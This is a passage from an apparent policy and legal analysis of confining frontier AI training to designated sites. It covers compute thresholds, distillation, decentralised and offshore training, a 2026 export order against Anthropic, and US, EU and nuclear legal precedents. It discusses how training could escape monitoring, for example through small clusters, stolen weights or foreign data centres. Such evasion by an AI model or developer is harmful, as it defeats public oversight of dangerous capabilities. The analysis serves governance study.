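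Better algorithms undermine any fixed threshold more slowly. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite:

FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today ÷ 3^t

A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. Roughly 400 H100s, which would fit in a modest server room, could then train it in three months.

This extrapolates from an average, but progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. S.5616 would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to its definition of a frontier model at least every two years. At the average rate, the compute needed to train an equally capable model could have fallen ninefold between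 reviews while the threshold stayed the same.

How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. A threshold that stays near the frontier is enough to monitor the most capable models of the day, but not to keep particular capabilities inside secure sites.

### Work that a pre-training rule would miss

A rule written for giant pre-training runs would leave out several activities that can make a model more dangerous.

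Reinforcement learning is the most important stage for this question. The copies of the model that attempt tasks need new weights only occasionally, so they can run almost anywhere. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used volunteers' machines around the world in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The Virginia campus could carry out this stage without a certificate if the law counted each building's work separately.

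Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further training, usually takes even less compute. The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many with weights that anyone could download. They thought governments could no longer stop people from using those models but could stop anyone from changing them substantially. But sixteen H100s could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit in about ten weeks, so this rule too depends on finding small clusters.

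The FRONTIER Act would count all the compute that has gone into a model. This brings both activities under the rule, but it would cover too much if the rule confined training to designated facilities. A hospital that spent an hour adapting a very large open model to its own records would have to do that work at a designated facility. The law would need an exemption for small changes, and regulators would have to accept that some exempt changes could remove a model's safeguards.

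In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a more capable one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models made by fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-weight model would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in 13 hours. Even if the larger model was trained in a heavily guarded building, anyone with an account can get its answers. The larger model's developer can make copying harder by watching for customers who collect answers on a huge scale, but it does this through its service, not at the training site.

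A developer can use a finished model internally to write code, design experiments or produce training data for its successor. This is not training, and it can be done on whatever computers are convenient. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new model than to check what an existing one is doing. They mostly did not restrict such use because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that reason is weaker now.

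### Copies that leave the building

A thief could run a stolen model with a trillion weights on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft. The weights would occupy a terabyte at one byte each, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total.

Splitting the training also creates more copies to steal. Under DiLoCo, each site or group holds a complete model and trains it locally. Google's version keeps another copy in the central program that combines the updates. In the Covenant run, strangers in unknown places all had the current weights, which was acceptable because the developers meant to publish them. A company training a secret model across five campuses would need equally good protection at all five.

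### Moving the run abroad

A developer that dislikes one country's list of permitted sites may be able to train in another. It can rent a foreign data centre and control the run from its existing office, without shipping any chips. Low-communication training also lets it do part of the run at home and the rest abroad.

Chip export controls limit how many countries could host such a run. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. The countries that control these supplies could refuse to sell chips to places that allowed unrestricted training. Scher and colleagues would deny chips to every country outside their proposed treaty. They would restrict chipmaking equipment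 even more tightly, because chips last a few years but a factory can keep making them for much longer.

Because export controls let allies buy the chips, Britain, Japan or Norway could host American developers unless their governments adopted the same rule. China has its own chip industry, though a less advanced one. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An approved-site rule would slow American developers much less than a complete stop, so it should do less to help Chinese companies catch up.

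Chips that can report their location would make it harder to move hardware secretly. Foster and members of both parties introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require high-end AI chips to have this ability. Manufacturers and distributors would keep a database of where their chips were and tell the government if one turned up somewhere else. Foster thinks a locked-down smartphone wired into a data centre's network could check locations cheaply. He also identified a possible weakness, since Nvidia's public documents seemed inconsistent about whether a debugging mode could bypass the chip's security at start-up.

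Even a perfect location report shows only where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia can be exactly where its owner registered it while training a model for a developer in California. S.5616 would have come closer to addressing this problem by requiring cloud companies to record a foreign customer's identity, its true owners and where the customer would use the service. But these checks would have applied only to foreign customers, so they would not have identified an American company renting chips overseas.

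### Why the largest runs are still hard to hide

Frontier training remains visible to some degree because it still needs a very large number of chips in total, and those chips need electricity wherever they are. The table assumes that each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its top speed at 16-bit precision and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a site.

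| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP alone | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 79 years | Probably difficult |

A developer would need 32 sites of 1,000 chips each to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months. The chips alone would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices. A run as large as Grok 4 would take 160 such sites and $5 billion. Each site would be inconspicuous, but buying, installing and connecting that many chips would involve suppliers, electricians, network companies and hundreds of staff, any of whom could reveal the project. The Covenant participants, at full strength, had the equivalent of about 360 H100s and would have needed more than 20 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

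Epoch AI's list of large data centres is further evidence that a frontier training run can be tied to a place. Its researchers can identify dozens of sites big enough for such a run and estimate their capacity, without any power to inspect them. A government with access to sales records and electricity accounts should do better. Frontier compute has also been growing about fivefold a year, faster than algorithms have been reducing the compute needed for a given capability. As long as that continues, the newest and most capable models will come from huge data centres.

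This is a good answer to the worry that a private company might train a frontier model in secret. It is weaker against a government willing to hide a project on its own territory, and it does not help with a run that openly falls outside the rule, such as one split between two half-size campuses.

### Conduct rules under the same pressure

Rules on training conduct have the same problem with thresholds as rules on location. A duty to test any model above 10^26 FLOP misses a larger share of dangerous capability each year as algorithms improve, and a distilled model can fall below the threshold just as easily. A thief who runs stolen weights will ignore a testing duty as readily as a list of designated sites. Regulators also depend on developers to count their FLOP honestly, and they can check that count against a register of large sites.

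Splitting a run makes much less difference when the duty belongs to the developer and the threshold applies to the model. If sites in Texas and Ohio each contribute 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the total is 5 × 10^26 regardless of where the sites are or how slow the link between them is. Under S.5616, which contains both approaches, dividing a large site in two would have removed it from the register of data centres, but the developer would still have had to protect the weights and reduce the listed risks during training.

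Moving abroad would also have made less difference under the bill, because its duties applied to models that people in the United States could use. A developer training in Norway could have escaped them only by giving up its American users, though inspecting the work there would still have required Norway's help. A location rule could use the same method by banning the sale of models trained at unapproved sites, but officials would then have to establish where each foreign model was trained.

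A run like Covenant-72B would be hard to regulate under either approach if it grew large enough to matter. A named company organised Covenant-72B, so a regulator could impose duties on the company even though it could not inspect the 70 anonymous participants. But most of California's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which a collective of volunteers might never earn. If nobody organised the run, the authorities would have to act against each participant or the suppliers of their chips.

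## Legal authority and constitutional limits

In the United States, Congress could almost certainly pass either a conduct rule or a location rule for frontier training, but the president probably could not impose either in full without a new statute. A location rule would face stronger property claims than a conduct rule, because companies have already spent billions of dollars on buildings it might exclude. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of rule for AI training, so the arguments rely on cases about other industries, such as brickmaking, cinemas and waste disposal.

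### What Congress can do

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power covered even cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing, taken together, affects the national market. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), however, the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, itself a rule about location, because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. Frontier training is an economic activity, since developers buy chips, rent data centres and sell the results across the country.

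The FRONTIER Act is still drafted to stay within this power. The House text defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and covers models used in such commerce as well as those sold in it. A location statute could use the same wording.

Congress could also let an agency choose the sites if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. That requirement is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for failing it since 1935. If Congress named the sites itself, it would have to avoid passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on Kaspersky Lab's software on government computers because it was meant to protect the computers. A list that left out one developer's sites because legislators disliked the company would be harder to defend.

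### What the president could do alone

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. An order confining training to designated facilities would therefore need a statute, and probably a clear one. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted that power.

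The leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), involved a distinction similar to the one between conduct and location. The Environmental Protection Agency had long set limits based on how cleanly a power station could run. In 2015 it set limits based partly on moving production from coal plants to gas, wind and solar plants elsewhere, and the Supreme Court held that it lacked the authority to do so. By analogy, an agency with a general power over AI security might be able to set standards for protecting model weights but not to order developers to train in designated facilities. But no court has drawn that analogy, and the result would depend on the statute.

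The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry in the national interest, is the most promising existing statute for a register. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey from July 2024, describes how President Biden used the act's information-gathering power to make developers report on training and security. The reporting requirements in his order also covered the location of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a future president could issue a similar one.

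The act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, though it says this would be a more aggressive use of the act than any before. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended. The licensing conditions could presumably include training at an approved site.

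The act's usual purpose is to get companies to produce more. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without limits on military use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to a Lawfare essay, it is doubtful that the act clearly allows the government to demand a product that a company does not already make, and the major questions doctrine would probably count against such a demand. Forbidding production in particular buildings would stretch the act in a different way, by using it to restrict production rather than increase it.

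The Defense Production Act's current status is also a little unclear. Congress had extended it to September 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In October the administration said it would use the act to fund fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*), which suggests that at least the funding power is still in force.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a weaker basis for either rule. It lets the president respond to a foreign threat by blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest. If a developer trains in Texas on its own chips, the president has little to block, although the government might point to foreign investors. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that IEEPA also forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model or its answers.

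In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs. It read the act narrowly, holding that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Only three justices joined the part of the opinion based on the major questions doctrine, so that part is not binding precedent, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney notes. The holding on tariffs is settled, but it is unclear how strictly the Court would apply the doctrine to an emergency order about AI.

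### The export-control order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026).

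The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's two legal grounds for the controls. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to tell a company by letter that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

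Each ground raised difficulties. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counted as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided the user received no underlying technology or source code. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

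The government's best reply is that access to a model may give away some of the technology, because a foreign company could copy the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because export rules don't cover merely potential access to technology. They also don't cover showing a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer might reverse-engineer it. Rozenshtein considers the order at least plausible and thinks the weights themselves are the clearest fit for export law.

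No court decided who was right. An agency can leave an order's legality unresolved by withdrawing it quickly. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, after what the department called "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Similarly, in a dispute over files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the constitutional claims were moot because the agency had stopped regulating the files, as the US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*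 (2023) records.

The order did not regulate training, so Anthropic could have started another run the same evening in any building. Levin notes in *What Anthropic's Export-Control Shutdown Reveals About AI Governance* that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The order applied to one developer, and its terms restricted foreigners rather than Americans. It came closest to affecting development through Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar order about an unfinished model could keep foreign researchers away from it and slow the work considerably.

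Export law could more easily support a rule limiting frontier training to certain countries than one limiting it to certain buildings. The Commerce Department could require a licence before a developer sent model weights from Texas to Norway, but sending them to Ohio involves no export unless a foreign national receives them. The department already has something like an approved-site rule for data centres abroad. Since 2024 they have been able to apply for a status that lets them receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment, if they meet conditions on security and use.

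The government also gained informal influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for its future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal", S&P Global (2026) reports. Officials might use this influence to press a developer to train at a particular site, though the developer could refuse and challenge their authority in court.

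### Would a location rule take property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If a law limited frontier AI training to named sites and omitted a new gigawatt data center campus, the owner would still have the land, the building and the chips. The owner would therefore have to argue that the regulation itself amounts to a taking.

In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), one of the closest precedents, the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brickyard owner after Los Angeles banned brickmaking in his district. He claimed that the ban had reduced his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000.

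Modern law is somewhat more favourable to owners. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must normally pay if a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land. A data centre excluded from training can still run finished models for customers, so that rule almost certainly would not apply. A court would instead apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

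Most of the $44 billion cost of a typical gigawatt campus is computing hardware, which the owner could move to a listed site. If exclusion reduced the campus's value to $33 billion, the loss would be 25 per cent, and courts have rejected claims for much larger losses. The owner's better argument is that it built a lawful training site and the government then changed the rules. However, Congress has been discussing AI regulation for years, so a court might not find the change very surprising.

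The owner would therefore probably lose. The owner would have a stronger case if the government designated only its own facility and charged developers to use it, because the rule would then look more like a transfer of business than protection of the public. Congress could reduce the risk of a successful takings claim by phasing in the rule or offering compensation. An owner who wins such a claim normally receives payment, and the rule stays in force.

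A rule requiring training to take place at approved sites mostly avoids takings claims. In *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes* (1985), the Supreme Court held that requiring a permit does not by itself take property. An owner has a claim only if the authority refuses the permit and the refusal leaves the property without a worthwhile use. The owner of an old data center that could never meet the standard might sue, but would still have to explain why the building could not be used to run models for customers instead.

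Ordinary conduct rules rarely take property, but requiring resident examiners could raise a takings question. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court distinguished safety inspections, particularly those required as a condition of a permit. An approved-site rule could make inspection a condition of the site's certificate, so it may be slightly less vulnerable to a takings challenge than a conduct rule without a licence.

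### Is training a form of speech?

A developer might argue that the First Amendment protects training because a model produces text, and protects publishing weights because weights are information. Federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of those courts also said that the government may regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses, and upheld an order against publishing a program for unlocking DVDs.

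The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are speech. The argument for First Amendment protection is stronger for publishing a model than for training one, because most of training is running machines and people don't read the weights it produces. But developers do choose what a model learns and how it should answer, and the Court has protected editorial choices in other settings.

A court might also notice that a compute threshold singles out a few companies that make tools for expression. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that exempted the first $100,000 of purchases each year and so fell on only a handful of newspapers. The government would answer that it chose the threshold because of the models' danger, not the content of their output. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court accepted a similar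 argument when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

If the First Amendment applies, a content-neutral rule about where training happens should receive more lenient review than licensing based on content. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), a city had banned adult cinemas within 1,000 feet of homes, schools, parks and churches. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because the city was trying to prevent crime and falling property values near the cinemas, and because 520 acres remained open to them. A rule about training sites could pass the same test if it served an important purpose and left developers a realistic place to train. An approved-site rule would leave them one if certificates were available, but a rule confining training to a single government site with a three-year queue might not.

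A law that allowed a model's release only if officials approved of its answers would face much stricter review, because it would regulate content and block speech in advance. Conduct rules can also raise free-speech problems when they force companies to publish their views. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated subjects such as hate speech. A safety framework is more factual than those reports, but a developer could try the same argument against a duty to publish one. A duty to report confidentially to a regulator would be easier to defend than a duty to publish.

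Even a neutral location rule becomes unlawful if officials use it to punish a critic. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the dispute that followed, in February and March 2026, the federal government declared the company a "supply chain risk", stopped federal agencies from using its products and told defence contractors to cut their ties with it. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The ruling is from a trial court and did not concern training, but the rule against retaliation is well established. Officials who controlled a short list of lawful sites would have a powerful way to punish a developer, so a statute would need to limit their discretion over which developers may use the sites.

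### Fair procedure in choosing sites

The same ruling gives guidance on due process, the requirement that the government act fairly before it deprives someone of liberty or property. How much procedure a site owner can demand depends partly on who makes the decision.

If Congress lists the sites in a general law, owners have no right to individual hearings under the Supreme Court's holding on general rules in *Bi-Metallic Investment v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). An agency that decides on a particular site usually owes the owner more process. But under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), someone who wants a government benefit has a property right in it only if the law entitles them to it. A statute creates that entitlement if it requires the agency to certify every building that meets the standard, but may not if it lets the agency pick whichever sites seem best. Under the second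 kind of statute, an owner who was never listed could have little basis for an appeal. An owner whose site the agency removes from the list has a better case.

In Anthropic's case, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra procedure and the burden on the government. The government's main stated fear was that Anthropic could disable its models or change their behaviour during a military operation. The judge found, and the government did not dispute, that the company had no access to the models once the military had deployed them. A chance to reply beforehand could have cleared this up. She held that, without an emergency, the government had to give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer before acting.

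An earlier decision, *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), applied similar requirements to a dispute about location. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that, even in a national security case, the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

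These cases suggest a reasonable minimum for site selection:

- the agency publishes its criteria, such as protection against theft, access for inspectors and isolation from outside networks;
- it gives written reasons and the unclassified evidence before refusing or removing a site;
- the owner has time to reply or fix the problem;
- a court can review the decision.

The cases fairly directly support requiring notice, evidence and a chance to reply, at least for an owner who would lose something. An appeal to a separate official inside the agency would be sensible, but the Constitution does not clearly require one. In an emergency, such as a theft in progress, officials may shut a site first and hold the hearing promptly afterwards.

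The June export order fell well short of this model. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked what evidence the department had used and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Export law also exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies, so a developer would have to rely on narrower claims. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recommends that Congress guarantee disclosure and judicial review whenever the executive restricts a model, whichever power it uses. A new training statute could include both from the start.

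### What states and towns can still decide

States already regulate AI developers and data centres, and how much of that power they kept under a new federal law would depend mainly on the law's wording. Nuclear power is the best-known example of dividing such authority between the federal government and the states.

In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. Pacific Gas and Electric argued that federal law preempted the ban. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that the federal government controlled nuclear safety, but upheld the ban. States had kept their traditional authority over whether a plant was needed, what it cost and how land was used. California argued that a plant with nowhere to send its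 waste might have to shut down at great expense. The Court accepted this economic reason and declined to search for the legislators' true motives.

California would have lost if it had justified the ban by the danger of radiation. Courts have since disagreed about how closely to examine a state's motives. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that could have closed a nuclear plant, because the record showed that legislators were worried about radiation. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court let Virginia ban uranium mining, and three justices in the majority warned against inquiring into legislators' motives.

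No federal statute yet reserves AI safety to the federal government as the Atomic Energy Act reserves nuclear safety. One draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would displace state laws on model development for three years, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. The SAFE AI Act and Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would both leave stricter state laws in place. In December 2025 President Trump asked his advisers for a proposal that would override state AI laws but not most state rules on data centre infrastructure. An executive order alone cannot displace state law in this way.

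If Congress displaced state rules on model development but left land use to the states, the nuclear cases suggest these results:

| State or local measure | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A two-year pause on all data centres above 20 megawatts, because of electricity bills | Survives |
| A town's limits on noise, height and water use | Survive |
| A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP, for fear of losing control of a model | Displaced |
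| A state certificate for the security of model weights at training sites | Probably displaced, although it applies to buildings |
| A pause on all large data centres whose sponsors talked mainly about dangerous AI | Uncertain, because courts disagree about motives |

These are predictions about a law that Congress has not passed. Most of November's ballot measures on data centres should be closer to the first two rows, because they do not single out AI training. A temporary pause is unlikely to require compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that 32 months of building bans around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking that required compensation.

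Local powers matter most under a named-site rule. If federal law allowed frontier training at only two campuses, a town could restrict half the country's lawful sites by refusing one of them permission to expand. Congress would probably need to override local zoning, as it has for interstate gas pipelines. Under an approved-site rule or conduct rules alone, a developer that lost a zoning dispute could build somewhere else.

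A state that named sites itself would face another limit, because states may not favour local businesses over those elsewhere. Clarkstown, New York, required all the town's rubbish to pass through one privately run depot, but the Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *C & A Carbone v. Clarkstown* (1994). In 2007, the Court allowed two New York counties to send their rubbish to publicly owned depots. A state could therefore defend a publicly owned training site more easily than a private one, though AI training, unlike rubbish disposal, is not a traditional local service.

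### The European Union

The EU has no general power to regulate dangerous activities. The AI Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the internal market work. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade.

An approved-site rule could probably satisfy Article 114 if a data centre certified in Sweden could train models for customers throughout the EU without a separate certificate for each member state. A list of sites chosen for national security would be harder to justify, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

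A member state that acted alone would have to respect freedom of establishment, the right of a company from one EU country to set up business in another. Under the *Gebhard* judgment (1995), a national restriction must apply without discrimination, serve an important public interest, be suitable for that purpose and go no further than necessary. If France allowed frontier training only at French sites, it would also have to comply with a 2018 EU regulation that prohibits governments from requiring companies to process non-personal data in a particular country, unless the requirement is justified by public security and proportionate.

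Security can justify substantial restrictions on trade. *Campus Oil* (1984) concerned an Irish rule requiring petrol importers to buy part of their supply from the country's only refinery, which the state owned. The Court of Justice accepted the rule because Ireland would need a refinery in a crisis, provided that importers did not have to buy more than was necessary to keep the refinery running.

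The outcome of a dispute over AI would probably depend on whether a less restrictive rule would work as well. A developer would point out that the AI Act already requires adequate cybersecurity wherever it trains, and that inspectors could check this without a list of permitted sites. The government would need evidence that certifying sites in advance, or limiting their number, gave protection that those duties could not. An approved-site rule with public criteria and a right of appeal would have a fair chance of being upheld. A named-site rule would need much stronger evidence, since it would exclude buildings that were just as secure.

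### Turning a treaty into domestic law

The US president could ratify a treaty confining frontier training to designated facilities only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The government could instead use an agreement that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary legislation.

Ratifying a treaty would probably not be enough to bind a developer. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaties create obligations between countries but have no direct force in American courts until Congress passes a law. Congress would also have to create any criminal penalties, and it should write them precisely. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and letterbox. The Court refused to read the law so broadly without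 a clear statement from Congress. A statute that banned "advanced AI training" outside listed sites without defining the threshold, the site or the treatment of fine-tuning would risk a similarly narrow reading.

A treaty would not remove the constitutional objections, because the Supreme Court has held since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override individual rights. Developers could still raise claims about property, speech and fair procedure, and could also object to foreign inspectors. The law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the objection to inspectors by requiring American officials to get a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection, and by letting companies sue the United States for certain harm that inspectors cause.

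In Britain, ministers can ratify a treaty if Parliament does not object, but they need an Act of Parliament to make training at an unlisted site a crime. The EU would probably have to join alongside its member states, because a treaty on AI training would cover both the internal market and national security. Each member state would then have to approve the treaty under its own constitution.

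## Who would control the facilities, and what confinement would cost

Even with clear legal authority, a government that confined frontier training would have to decide who approves, owns and runs the facilities. Those people would gain power over every developer that needed to train there. Their power would depend largely on whether a developer they turned away could train elsewhere.

### Three ways to run the sites

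Private companies could keep their data centres while a public authority certified the buildings. The state could instead own the sites and rent computing power to developers. Or a single national or international operator could do all frontier training itself, as the proposed consortium MAGIC would.

| | Private sites with public certification | State sites rented to developers | One national or international operator |
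|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse entry | The owner can refuse a tenant; the certifier can refuse a building | The state, as landlord | The operator, which picks its own staff and projects |
| Who sees the weights | The developer; perhaps the owner's technicians; inspectors if the law lets them | The developer; perhaps state technicians | The operator's staff |
| Who can stop a run | The developer, the owner or the certifier | The developer or the state | The operator, or its member governments if the treaty lets them |

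Chips that keep the weights encrypted could limit what a landlord's technicians see, but the landlord could still cut the power.

If the sites are privately owned, a developer that falls out with its landlord can look for another certified building, but it may have few to choose from. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, and some of the biggest owners, such as Google and Microsoft, build competing models. A shortage of certified space would strengthen those owners, so certification could require owners to rent spare capacity to all developers on equal terms.

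A state that owned the only lawful sites would be landlord, regulator and customer at once. When the federal government punished Anthropic in early 2026 for its public criticism, the company could still train its models. If the state had been its only possible landlord, it might not have been able to. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme after the war, had a similar mix of roles. It regulated nuclear safety while also making weapons and promoting the industry (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). Congress eventually disbanded it and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. A government that confined AI training could assign the roles of landlord and regulator to separate agencies from the start.

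A single operator would have the most power, because nobody else could lawfully do the work. Hausenloy and colleagues would require MAGIC's scientists to sign secrecy agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and to promise not to work on similar projects after they left. These terms would help protect the models, but the people who knew most about the models would find it risky to expose misconduct. They also accept that security may require many countries to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up frontier training in return for a promise of shared benefits.

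### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has tried both a state monopoly and licensed private ownership for nuclear energy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of nearly all facilities for producing fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission also owned all such material in the country and had to compensate anyone who already held some. A laboratory could own a production facility only for research, and only if the facility was too small to make enough material for a weapon within a reasonable time. The Commission had to supply researchers with enough material for widespread independent work, but never enough for a bomb.

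The 1946 Act allowed large-scale production only at plants the Commission owned, so its effect was close to that of a named-site rule, although it did not list sites. The Commission could hire companies to run its plants if they accepted frequent inspections, followed its security rules and did not subcontract without permission.

Mazuzan and Walker trace the monopoly to the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to the beginning of the Cold War. Some of its champions were conservatives who had opposed big government throughout their careers. Congress argued mainly about whether civilians or the military should be in charge.

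The monopoly lasted eight years. Herbert Brownell, then Attorney General, gave the Eisenhower administration's reasons for ending it in *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise* (1957). He said that Britain and the Soviet Union were making rapid progress towards commercial nuclear power by 1953. Reactors could compete with ordinary power stations sooner abroad, where electricity cost more. The administration believed that private firms would develop the technology fastest.

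Brownell was defending his own government's law, but other accounts support him. An encyclopedia entry, *Atomic Energy Acts*, says that the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, after which the United States had less to gain from extreme secrecy and needed allies more. It also says that the Republicans, who by then had a majority on the congressional atomic energy committee, had always favoured private ownership. Time reported that the Commission itself asked Congress to let companies own reactors.

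The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let them do so under licence, an arrangement much closer to an approved-site rule. Once the Commission had found a type of reactor commercially useful, it had to license any applicant who could meet the safety standards, agreed to share safety and security information, and proposed a project worth the material it would use. It had to refuse foreign-controlled companies and anyone whose licence would endanger security or public health. It was to keep regulation of research reactors to a minimum.

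Congress gave up less control than this suggests. The government still owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium, including the fuel in private reactors, and according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* it remained the owner until 1964. Private firms still could not make weapons, and anyone with access to secret nuclear data needed a background check. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back the material or order a private plant to operate, though it had to pay for any damage this caused.

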